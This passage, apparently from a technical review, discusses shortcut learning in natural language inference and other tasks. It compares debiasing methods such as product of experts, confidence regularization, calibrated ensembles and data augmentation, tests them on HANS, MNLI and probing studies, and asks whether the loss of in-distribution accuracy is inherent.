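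Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to each version of the text. They use equal weights if checks on unlabeled test data suggest that the estimates are unreliable.

In the other task, the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence giving the user's opinion. The table shows AUROC averaged over six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on both the text and the labels. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is for models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was uninformative.

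| Task | Shortcut in the test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Averaging over edits | Balanced fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | as in training | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.707 |
| | uninformative | 0.563 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| | reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation | as in training | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.958 |
| | uninformative | 0.747 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| | reversed | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |

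Averaging lowered in-distribution AUROC by 0.236 in mathematics and 0.067 in occupation compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But balanced fine-tuning is a fairer baseline because it shows what a model can do without the shortcut. Compared with that baseline, averaging lost nothing in mathematics and 0.037 in occupation, so most of the combined drop came from losing the benefit of the shortcut. When the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut, averaging did not lower AUROC on either task.

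Test-time averaging can't supply what the model failed to learn. When Matton and colleagues fine-tuned only on the labels, averaging scored 0.676 in mathematics, compared with 0.786 for balanced fine-tuning. The edits had removed the opinion's influence, so the lower score probably means the model was worse at judging the mathematics. Ordinary training can cause this. Once the opinion makes the model nearly certain of the correct label, the model learns little more from that example, even if the example has full weight in the loss.

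The method requires a known shortcut with known values, and an editor that can change it without altering anything else. Simple rules were enough to replace the opinion sentences, but the gender edits needed another large language model. The fine-tuned model also has to make a prediction for every version of the input.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

If a normally trained model is better in-distribution and a debiased one is better elsewhere, the two can be combined. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) choose a temperature for each model so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on in-distribution validation data, then average the two models' probabilities. Without calibration, an overconfident standard model could dominate the average.

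Their theory covers a close variant that multiplies the probabilities, and it assumes that the two models' outputs are independent once the label is fixed. Suppose there are two equally common labels and the robust model gives the correct one a probability of 0.7. There are three cases:

- **The shortcut works.** The standard model gives the correct label 0.9, and the ensemble gives it 0.95.
- **The shortcut is missing.** The standard model has no preference, and the ensemble gives the correct label 0.7, the same as the robust model.
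- **The shortcut is reversed.** The standard model gives the correct label 0.1, and the ensemble gives it 0.21 and gets the answer wrong.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model when the shortcut is missing or when both models' evidence is equally weakened. When the shortcut is reversed, the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of the two models.

The experiments fit this pattern. On 11 natural shifts, mostly in image classification, such as photographs from new places, average accuracy was as follows:

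| Model | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

Part of this improvement comes from using two models rather than one. On the subset of datasets where Kumar and colleagues checked this, a pair of standard models scored 90.7% in-distribution and a pair of robust models scored 76.2% out-of-distribution. The mixed pair, with one model of each kind, scored 91.8% and 76.5%, so it still beat the standard pair in-distribution and barely beat the robust pair out-of-distribution.

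On MNLI, one of three datasets with a reversed shortcut, the robust model's training gave more weight to examples in which negation did not signal contradiction. In-distribution accuracy was 82.9% for the standard model, 81.5% for the robust model and 82.8% for the ensemble, so the ensemble recovered nearly all of the loss. But on each model's worst group of examples, the standard model scored 65.5%, the robust model scored 77.4%, and the ensemble fell between them.

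HANS poses the same difficulty, so adding the bias-only model back at test time hurt Utama and colleagues' debiased model there. Such an ensemble is therefore a good choice when the shortcut is likely to disappear in new data rather than mislead the model.

Calibration needs only ordinary validation data, but the robust model may need more. For MNLI, it required labels showing which training examples contained negation. Each prediction also requires running both models. Kumar and colleagues suggest distilling the two into one, which would resemble Niu and Zhang's training with two teachers.

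## Does preserved accuracy show that the shortcut is gone?

Utama and colleagues treat preserved accuracy as a sign that a model has improved "for the right reasons". They argue that a debiased model that has learned a more general way to do the task should still solve the examples that the ordinary model solved, even those that contain the shortcut. A model that gains on HANS but loses on MNLI may only have become biased in another direction.

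A drop in accuracy is a good reason for suspicion, but preserved accuracy doesn't show that the shortcut is gone, because a model that keeps using the shortcut also keeps its accuracy. Suppose a model can't work out the answer to 10% of the test examples. On those, the shortcut gives the right answer 60% of the time, and guessing without it is right 40% of the time. Giving up the shortcut then lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. If accuracy stays the same, the model has either made up those 2 points by improving elsewhere or kept using the shortcut. With confidence regularization, the model probably still relies on the shortcut to some extent, as models did in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments with planted tokens.

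### What debiased models still encode

Mendelson and Belinkov looked for the shortcut inside the model. They trained BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, both normally and with product of experts, focal loss or confidence regularization. They then froze each model and took the vector it computes for a whole sentence pair just before the final classification layer. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from this vector whether the pair had a certain surface feature. HANS targets two of these features, overlap and subsequence. The third is negation, meaning that the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negative words.

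Half of the pairs in each probing dataset had the feature. A probe can reach high accuracy just by training on enough data, so Mendelson and Belinkov also measured how quickly it learned. They trained it on 2% of the data, then 3%, 4.4% and so on, each time using it to predict the labels of the next portion. Every prediction costs −log₂ of the probability given to the right label. If L is the total cost in bits for n pairs with K possible labels, then

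compression = n · log₂ K / L

A probe that learns nothing has a compression of 1. The overlap probe for MNLI had 18,542 training pairs, so encoding its labels takes 18,542 bits without any information from BERT. It takes about 5,800 bits at a compression of 3.2 and about 4,000 at 4.6. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Model | Overlap, MNLI | Subsequence, MNLI | Overlap, SNLI | Subsequence, SNLI | Negation, MNLI | Negation, FEVER |
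|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.57 | 1.64 |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.42 | 2.97 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Focal loss | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.66 | 3.04 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made all three features easier to extract, and debiasing usually made them even easier to extract. The clearest increase for confidence regularization was on MNLI, where the probe's accuracy for overlap also rose from 88.8% to 92.3%. On FEVER, the increases were no larger than the variation between seeds. A model can become more robust without encoding more of the shortcut. On SNLI, confidence regularization made overlap and subsequence harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did, yet accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS rose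 from 48.4% to 62.0% for lexical overlap and from 2.4% to 14.9% for subsequence.

Mendelson and Belinkov go further and argue that the more robust a debiased model is, the more of the shortcut it encodes. Across models, robustness and shortcut encoding were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation on MNLI, at −0.26. But each comparison includes only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the usual 5% level. They found better evidence by varying one method: as they raised the exponent γ in focal loss from 1 to 4, the overlap and subsequence shortcuts became steadily easier to extract on MNLI.

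Debiasing might produce richer representations of everything, not just of the shortcut. This was tested by probing the MNLI models for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. Debiased models scored slightly higher on average than the ordinary model, but the differences were mostly within the variation between seeds. Probe scores increased mainly for the shortcut features rather than for these general properties.

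This doesn't mean that debiased models use the shortcut more, because a probe only shows that information is present, and the final layer may ignore it or use it differently. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that their debiased models' errors correlated less with those of the bias-only model, so the predictions did depend less on the shortcut. Some debiasing objectives require the model to detect the shortcut. A student trained with confidence regularization can be less certain on biased examples only if it distinguishes them from other examples. Under the product of experts, the main model must be able to predict the bias-only model's output to offset its mistakes.

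Negation is also part of a sentence's meaning, and Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that extractable bias isn't necessarily bad. But their results show that a model can score better on a challenge set while the shortcut can still be extracted from its representation. This matters if someone reuses the representation, because a new final layer trained on biased data could easily pick the shortcut up again.

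### Do the gains carry over to other datasets?

If debiasing teaches a model more about the task, the model should do better on data not built around the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, debiased it against clues in the hypothesis and tested it on 12 other datasets, counting MNLI's matched and mismatched sets separately. Accuracy rose on all ten datasets outside MNLI, by an average of 1.2 points with focal loss and 1.1 with the product of experts. The largest gain was on SciTail, a set of science questions, where the product of experts raised accuracy from 67.6% to 71.4%.

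On MNLI, focal loss lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on one set and left it unchanged on the other, while the product of experts lowered it by 0.8 and 0.5 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected no gain there because MNLI has much the same shortcuts as SNLI. This suggests that the gains elsewhere came from models relying less on SNLI's shortcuts, with little improvement in inference itself.

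The gains may also be partly due to selection. For each target dataset, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose among seven debiasing strengths using that dataset's development data, while the ordinary model had nothing to tune. Models that differ only in their random seed can score differently out-of-distribution, so picking the best of seven could raise the score even if debiasing had no effect. A fair control would pick the best of seven ordinary models using the same development data. Utama and colleagues used no target data in their transfer tests, and confidence regularization gained only about half a point to a point on average.

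Improvements don't reliably carry over from one shortcut to another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against clues in the hypothesis on MNLI, accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.4% with the product of experts and 60.6% with focal loss.

*UNMASK* tested transfer to tasks less like NLI. It used NLI models' entailment probabilities, without further training, to classify the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2 and the topics of news articles in AG News. Over both tasks, with BERT and RoBERTa, debiased models did worse than ordinary ones in 23 of 30 comparisons, though most of the losses were small. BERT debiased with the product of experts gained 0.8 points on sentiment but lost 5.8 on topics, where the standard deviation was nearly 8.

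The only method with a clear benefit was Just Train Twice, which trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 3.0 points on sentiment and 9.0 on topics. But it lowered RoBERTa's HANS score by 2.0 points, so ranking models by HANS score would not have identified the one that transferred best. With BERT, it lowered topic accuracy by 12.6 points, with a standard deviation of almost 16.

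*UNMASK* suggests that the NLI shortcuts may have been useful on the new tasks. This is plausible for topics, because an article that shares words with a topic's name is probably about that topic. The losses are therefore weak evidence that debiasing harms understanding, but they don't show the general improvement that a more robust grasp of NLI might bring.

### Problems with the challenge sets

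Challenge sets are better targeted than transfer tests, but their scores can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the debiasing method. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models on MNLI, changing only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On average, any two of the models agreed on 93% of the MNLI development set. But their accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs labeled non-entailment in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. For pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

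Those lexical-overlap pairs are a sixth of HANS, so a seed that happens to raise accuracy on them from 28% to 55% adds 4.5 points to the overall score without any debiasing. Averaging over several runs reduces this problem, but with five runs per method, the difference between two averages in this category would still have a standard error of about 7.6 points.

Repeating only the fine-tuning also misses variation from pretraining, because studies usually start from the same publicly released BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated the pretraining too. On the non-entailment pairs in HANS, two models agreed 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 82% if they didn't. On MNLI, agreement fell less, from 94% to 90%. The usual error bars therefore understate how much a method's result could change with another pretrained BERT.

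Choosing settings on the test set makes the results better than a user should expect. Clark and colleagues did this for the entropy penalty in the learned-mixin, and chose strengths from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments, a factor of 400. Someone who doesn't know how the test data will differ from the training data has no way to find the right value. Clark and colleagues suggest tuning on development data with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets included such data.

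HANS also has limited variety, because its 30,000 pairs come from only 30 kinds of template. Accuracy can vary widely even within one category. Among the lexical-overlap pairs labeled non-entailment, McCoy and colleagues' models averaged 45% on those with conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists". They averaged 1% on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers". The overall score therefore depends heavily on which constructions the set includes. Clark and colleagues note that a model can solve HANS easily if its training data includes similar generated sentences, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect a general understanding of syntax.

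A debiased model can also replace the shortcut with its opposite and treat overlap as a sign of non-entailment. One way to check for this is to compare how often a model answers "entailment" when that is correct and when it is wrong. The table shows both rates, in percent, from Clark and colleagues' results. The last column is the difference, which would be 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one that answers "entailment" equally often in both cases.

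| Model | HANS pairs | Training method | "Entailment" when correct | "Entailment" when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | lexical overlap | ordinary | 96.3 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| BERT | lexical overlap | product of experts | 53.7 | 18.7 | 35.0 |
| BERT | subsequence | ordinary | 99.6 | 92.1 | 7.5 |
| BERT | subsequence | product of experts | 69.5 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| Recurrent model | constituent | ordinary | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.0 |
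| Recurrent model | constituent | learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 47.1 | 39.5 | 7.7 |

The recurrent model's accuracy on constituent pairs labeled non-entailment rose from 4% to 61%. That gain is misleading on its own, because the model had mostly stopped answering "entailment" and could still barely distinguish entailment from non-entailment. BERT got worse at making this distinction on lexical-overlap pairs and better on subsequence pairs.

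Even the subsequence result doesn't prove that BERT learned anything new about syntax. An ordinary model may already give true entailments a somewhat higher probability than false ones, even though it answers "entailment" for nearly all pairs. Making it more reluctant to give that answer would then raise its accuracy. AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks the pairs, would distinguish this from a real improvement, but Clark and colleagues report only accuracy.

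### Can ordinary datasets reveal shortcuts?

Researchers often test robustness on existing datasets from other sources. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this practice for question answering. They ranked popular models trained on SQuAD, along with some of their own, once by accuracy on five other datasets and once by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation data into questions that a shortcut can solve and questions that it can't, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

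They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Ranking models by accuracy on TriviaQA agreed best with the average shortcut ranking, with a τ above 0.8. The τ was about 0.76 for the adversarial version of SQuAD, only slightly above the 0.70 for SQuAD's ordinary validation data. It was 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. On some of these datasets, the most accurate model relied on shortcuts 23% more than the model that relied on them least.

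One reason is that datasets can share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same five shortcuts. The average drop in accuracy was 3% after training on SQuAD, but 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. A model could therefore do well on a new dataset because the old shortcut still works there. For the same reason, MNLI is a poor test for a model trained on SNLI. But sharing can't explain everything, because TriviaQA was the best of these datasets for detecting shortcuts even though models trained on it were among the most reliant on them.

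Questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for other reasons, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect difficulty rather than reliance on the shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues also compared mostly ordinary models, and the more accurate ones tended to rely less on shortcuts. That relationship may not hold for debiased models, whose accuracy can fall because they no longer use a shortcut.

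### A more convincing test

The most direct test changes the shortcut while keeping the correct label the same. *UNMASK* has a language model rewrite a sentence pair so that, for example, the negation disappears but the label still holds. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the new pair without seeing the original label. In an audit of 50 edited NLI pairs, a human reviewer judged that 45 had kept their label. *UNMASK* measures reliance on the shortcut as the average fall, after the edit, in the probability that the tested model gives to the label the shortcut favours.

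On BERT, debiasing weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. Removing a cue lowers the probability of its label, and the product of experts reduced this drop by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across seeds. Three versions of Deep Feature Reweighting reduced it by 60–62%. If the drop had been 15 points before debiasing, a 60% reduction would leave 6 points.

This measure can also rank methods differently than HANS does. Deep Feature Reweighting with full fine-tuning reduced the effect by 62% and scored 56.8% on HANS, while the product of experts reduced it by less but scored 63.8%. The two measures don't capture quite the same thing, since *UNMASK* also counts negation and sentence length, and neither can replace the other.

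Nobody has reported a test of confidence regularization that removes the cue and measures how much the model's probabilities change. The method is meant to make probabilities less extreme, so removing a cue could shift them less even if the model relied on the cue just as much. The test should also count how often the edit changes the model's answer. Self-distillation with one temperature for all examples would be a useful control.

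Reducing reliance on the shortcut is not enough if the model gets worse at the task. Retraining only the final layer with Deep Feature Reweighting reduced the effect of the edits by 62%, but BERT's accuracy on neutral MNLI pairs with negation fell from 62% to 38%. The test should therefore measure in-distribution accuracy separately for examples where the shortcut works and where it fails, and compare the debiased model with one trained on data in which the cue is uninformative. Those accuracies come from only 87 pairs, so the test would also need more of the rare examples that contradict a shortcut.

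Challenge sets would still be useful if they included natural sentences as well as templates, and if studies reported results for both labels along with AUROC. Researchers should fix all settings before looking at the test data and include datasets with different shortcuts. If the standard deviation is 12 points, as on the lexical-overlap pairs, they also need about 46 runs per method for a five-point difference to equal two standard errors. Some of those runs should start from different pretrained models.

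## Is the trade-off inherent?

The trade-off is partly inherent. A model that stops using a shortcut must lose in-distribution accuracy if the shortcut provides information about the label that the model can't get from the rest of the input. But the meaning of the two sentences should determine most NLI labels, so a model that understood them well enough would lose little. BERT's unavoidable loss therefore depends on the shortcut, and it is very small for complete word overlap on MNLI.

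### Why accuracy might have to fall

Let s be the shortcut feature and r the rest of the input. The most accurate in-distribution model picks the label with the highest probability given everything it can see, so the best possible accuracies are

with the shortcut: average of maxⱼ P(j | s, r)

without it: average of maxⱼ P(j | r)

The best accuracy from r alone can't exceed the best accuracy from r and s together, because a model that sees s can ignore it. The two are equal only if the best guess from r remains the best guess whatever the value of s.

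The product of experts is meant to produce the second. If its usual independence assumption holds and the labels are equally common, the ideal main model's output is P(j | s, r) divided by P(j | s) and rescaled, which equals P(j | r). The table shows an invented example in which the shortcut strongly suggests entailment.

| Label | Given the whole input | Given the shortcut alone | Ratio | Ideal main model |
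|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Neutral | 0.08 | 0.025 | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The main model predicts "neutral", which is wrong for 92% of such inputs in-distribution, while "entailment" would be right for 90% of them. Apart from the shortcut, the input favours "neutral", so a model that ignores the shortcut should predict it, and these errors are not a failure of training. Xiong and colleagues' theorem on in-distribution accuracy describes the same conflict for two labels.

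Confidence regularization handles this input differently. If the teacher's output is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the correct label is entailment, β is 0.95 and the target becomes (0.37, 0.33, 0.30). When the correct label is one of the other two, β is 0.025 and the target stays close to the teacher's output. Both targets give entailment the highest probability, so the student keeps the accuracy but still predicts the shortcut's answer.

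The result changes if the teacher has memorised its training labels. If it gives every correct label 0.98 and each of the other labels 0.01, the targets for these inputs average about (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). A student that couldn't tell the inputs apart would then learn almost no preference for entailment over neutral, and could lose much of the accuracy.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

When Clark and colleagues planted a token in MNLI, most of the accuracy lost through debiasing was the value of the token itself. They also tried two other kinds of token, and the same comparison with a model trained on random tokens works for all three:

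- **Indicator:** it names the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** it names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out.
- **Dependent:** it names the correct label 90% of the time in four fifths of the examples and is random in the rest. A second token, which the bias-only model doesn't see, marks which examples are which.

The scores below are percent accuracy for their recurrent model. The first and third columns use test data with the same token pattern as the training data.

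| Token | Normal training | Training on random tokens | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | Value of the token | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 86.49 | 78.94 | 77.65 | 7.55 | 1.29 |
| Excluder | 83.56 | 78.94 | 78.57 | 4.62 | 0.37 |
| Dependent | 87.90 | 78.86 | 76.65 | 9.04 | 2.21 |

Ignoring the token accounted for between 80% and 93% of the drop. The rest was avoidable in principle, and the last column's figures for it are slightly too low because the debiased models still got some help from the token. On test data with random tokens, the debiased models were 2.2, 1.0 and 3.1 points behind the models trained on random tokens.

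Avoiding a shortcut sacrifices more in-distribution accuracy when the shortcut is more reliable. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulation in which an object's shape determines its class and its colour agrees with the class at a chosen rate. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% accuracy throughout. As the colour's rate of agreement rose from 50% to 98%, an ordinarily trained model approached 99% accuracy on the training data, about 14 points above the shape-only predictor. When the colour was reversed, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14%.

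Both experiments add a clue that is unrelated to the rest of the input, and both use predictors that get many examples wrong. If a model is 79% accurate on MNLI without the added token, the token can help it with the other 21%. A more accurate model would have fewer errors for the token to correct, so ignoring it would lower accuracy less.

### Why one model might do well on both tests

Human performance shows that good accuracy on both MNLI and HANS is possible. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 crowd workers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, where people from the same pool reach about 92%, but they didn't follow the overlap rule, since they were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments. If a person can reach roughly 92% on MNLI from meaning alone, shortcuts can add at most about eight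 points for a model that reads as well as a person.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to do both. They added 30,000 generated pairs to MNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. The pairs used all 30 HANS templates but included no examples from HANS itself. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding these pairs. The last three columns cover the pairs labeled non-entailment, where the overlap rule fails.

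| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1 → 84.4 | 16 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 16 → 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 → 77.6 | 1 → 100 | 2 → 100 | 1 → 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 → 63.9 | 2 → 90 | 6 → 100 | 11 → 100 |
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4 → 66.0 | 1 → 26 | 2 → 74 | 3 → 100 |

After training on examples built from HANS's own templates, BERT and ESIM solved HANS without losing any MNLI accuracy. They stayed at 99–100% on examples where entailment was the correct label, so the gains didn't come from a general bias against predicting "entailment". No debiasing method comes close to these HANS scores, although training on the test's templates is a large advantage.

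A much smaller and less tailored addition to the training set gave a similar result. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object of MNLI sentences. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labeled as not entailed. Adding 1,215 such pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments from 28% to 73%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. About 400 pairs, 0.1% of the training set, were enough for a perfect score on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object.

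BERT also improved on constructions that Min and colleagues hadn't added to its training data. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailments with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases. Adding examples with shuffled words and random labels didn't help. Min and colleagues infer that BERT already represented much of the relevant syntax but that training on MNLI had done little to encourage its use. Passives were an exception, with only 13% accuracy, which suggests that BERT's representation of them was lacking.

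These experiments don't show that models can always become more robust without losing accuracy. Complete overlap is so rare in MNLI that a model that got every such pair wrong would lose only about 0.6 points, so MNLI accuracy was always likely to stay the same. On HANS, the swapped sentences lowered accuracy on pairs where the overlap rule is right, until the best model did about equally well on those and on pairs where the rule is wrong.

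The product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points in two of the studies, which by the same arithmetic is more than giving up the complete-overlap rule can explain. The bias-only models also used partial overlap and word similarity, which apply to many more pairs, and the main model lost training signal. On QQP the unavoidable loss could be larger, because word overlap is a strong clue for over half of the examples.

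### When the rest of the input is enough

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can conflict even in a simple linear model. Their theorem covers models that predict a number. Adding a shortcut feature lowers the in-distribution error and raises the out-of-distribution error, provided the shortcut's reliability changes enough between the two distributions.

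To see what the result depends on, suppose the target is y = x + e, where x is a reliable feature and e is noise that x can't predict. The shortcut is a noisy copy of the target, s = y + a·n, where n is a second noise term and its scale a differs between datasets. The noise terms e and n are independent, each with variance 1, and a is 0.5 in training.

A model that uses only x has an average squared error of 1 on any dataset. The best in-distribution model predicts 0.2x + 0.8s, and its error is

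0.2² + 0.8² · a²

The error is 0.2 in training. If a rises to 2 elsewhere, the error rises to 2.6, which is much higher than it would be if the model ignored the shortcut. If a rises only to 1, the error is 0.68 and the shortcut still helps. Without e, x would predict y perfectly, so the best weight on s would be zero and there would be no trade-off.

In NLI, e corresponds to whatever a model can't infer from the meaning of the sentence pair. Some of that comes from the model's limited understanding and shrinks as models improve. Some also comes from people disagreeing about how to label many pairs. A crowd worker's habits can help predict which label that worker chose for an ambiguous pair, and a model couldn't get that information by understanding the sentences better.

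The analysis treats the shortcut as separate from the reliable features, which is often false for language. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) classify shortcuts by two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** how likely the label is to change if the feature is replaced by something else.
- **Sufficiency:** how likely an example with a different label is to take on this label if someone adds the feature.

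A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Removing it from "The differential will not grow" can change the answer, but its presence doesn't make every hypothesis a contradiction. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment.

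A model needs features of this kind. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature and the label were independent, then repeatedly projected the feature out of the model's representation. Removing word overlap greatly lowered accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments, the pairs that robustness methods are supposed to help. Removing a planted "!!" had little effect. Erasing overlap lowers accuracy both on in-distribution data and on these pairs, so the loss doesn't buy robustness.

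The distinction also helps explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found shortcuts easier to extract after debiasing. Joshi and colleagues measured the same compression score and found that it rose for overlap, from 3.5 with ordinary training to 4.2 with the product of experts. The score for the planted punctuation fell from 47.6 to 42.9 with the product of experts, and to 10.2 when they balanced the training data. The results differ because a model has to represent overlap to combine it with syntax, but doesn't need to represent punctuation that predicts nothing.

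How much accuracy a debiased model must give up depends partly on what counts as a shortcut. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two definitions. The first treats every correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious. The second treats a correlation as spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. Under the first, the word "not" by itself should carry no information about the label, which discards useful evidence when "not" really does make contradictions more common. Under the second, a model can use that evidence if it also considers the context.

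### Model capacity and training data

A trade-off that is unavoidable for one model can be absent in another. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so when McCoy and colleagues added training pairs whose labels depend on it, the model could only become more or less likely to answer "entailment". It lost 6.4 points on MNLI and still got only 26% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right.

But a model that can represent syntax can still lose accuracy on MNLI. SPINN builds up each sentence's meaning along a parse tree and learned the generated pairs well, but it lost 3.1 points. ESIM, which has no parse tree, lost nothing. McCoy and colleagues report only one MNLI score per model with the generated pairs and one without, so differences as small as BERT's gain of 0.3 points mean little.

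Limited data can make a shortcut useful even when it adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models with fewer training examples than features. Suppose the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂. Since s is a combination of z₁ and z₂, the target can be computed without it.

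Now suppose there is one training example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and a target of 2. Many formulas fit it. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do:

- **Without the shortcut**, the model learns 2z₁ and gives z₂ no weight.
- **With the shortcut**, it learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The example gave no information about z₂, so the weight based on the shortcut is only a guess. The right weight is 2, and the model with the shortcut is closer to it than the model without whenever α is between 0 and 4. The model with the shortcut is exactly right at α = 2, but worse than the other model at α = −2.

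Khani and Liang then trained image and text classifiers with 500 or 1,000 labeled examples. In the first task, the classifier named the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits. The shortcut was the right digit's label, which matched the left digit's 90% of the time. The second task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photo wears lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. The third was to detect toxic comments, with words for identity groups as the shortcut. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over 50 runs.

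| Task | With the shortcut | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Lipstick | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Toxic comments | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

In self-training, the model with the shortcut labels many unlabeled examples. A second model then learns from those labels and the original ones, much as in distillation, except that it has no access to the shortcut. This recovered all of the lost accuracy on digits and more than half on the other two tasks. Word overlap is harder to hide from the second model because it is a relation between the two sentences.

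On the digits, the recovery reversed most of the gain from removing the shortcut. When the two digits differed, accuracy was 53.4% with the shortcut, 64.1% without it and 56.7% after self-training, so the student had learned some of the teacher's mistakes. On the photos, accuracy among celebrities with earrings but no lipstick barely fell, from 59.1% without the shortcut to 58.7% after self-training.

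More labeled data also narrowed the gap on the digits, as expected if the model relied on the shortcut only to make up for missing evidence. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar narrowing out-of-distribution, in a digit task with colour as the shortcut. With 500 training examples, a model trained the ordinary way scored 13 points below one trained on grey images. With 2,000, it scored 3 points below, and a model trained to hide the colour scored 1.5 points below.

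The mix of the added data matters as well as the amount. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, and varied the share of training examples chosen because a shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the share rose, both models did better on new kinds of shortcut and worse on ordinary examples.

The researchers suggest that the models may need shortcuts to do well on ordinary examples. But each added example replaced an ordinary one, so the models also trained on fewer examples of the kind they got worse at. McCoy and colleagues and Min and colleagues instead added their examples to a full training set, and a fair test on the larger models would do the same.

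### Can the model recognise the shift?

Two test sets conflict only over inputs that could appear in both. If they are the same size, the best single answer to an input x is the label j with the highest value of

P_in(x) · P_in(j | x) + P_out(x) · P_out(j | x)

where "in" and "out" stand for the two distributions. If x can occur in only one of them, the other term is zero and a model has nothing to trade. In Clark and colleagues' token test, any sentence pair could occur with any token in both sets, so no model could have the best possible accuracy on both.

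HANS is much easier to tell apart from MNLI, because its short, templated sentences are mostly about people such as doctors, lawyers and tourists. A model could score well on both tests by learning to analyse the syntax of such sentences while still using the word-overlap shortcut everywhere else. High accuracy on both would then be weak evidence of how it handles a third dataset.

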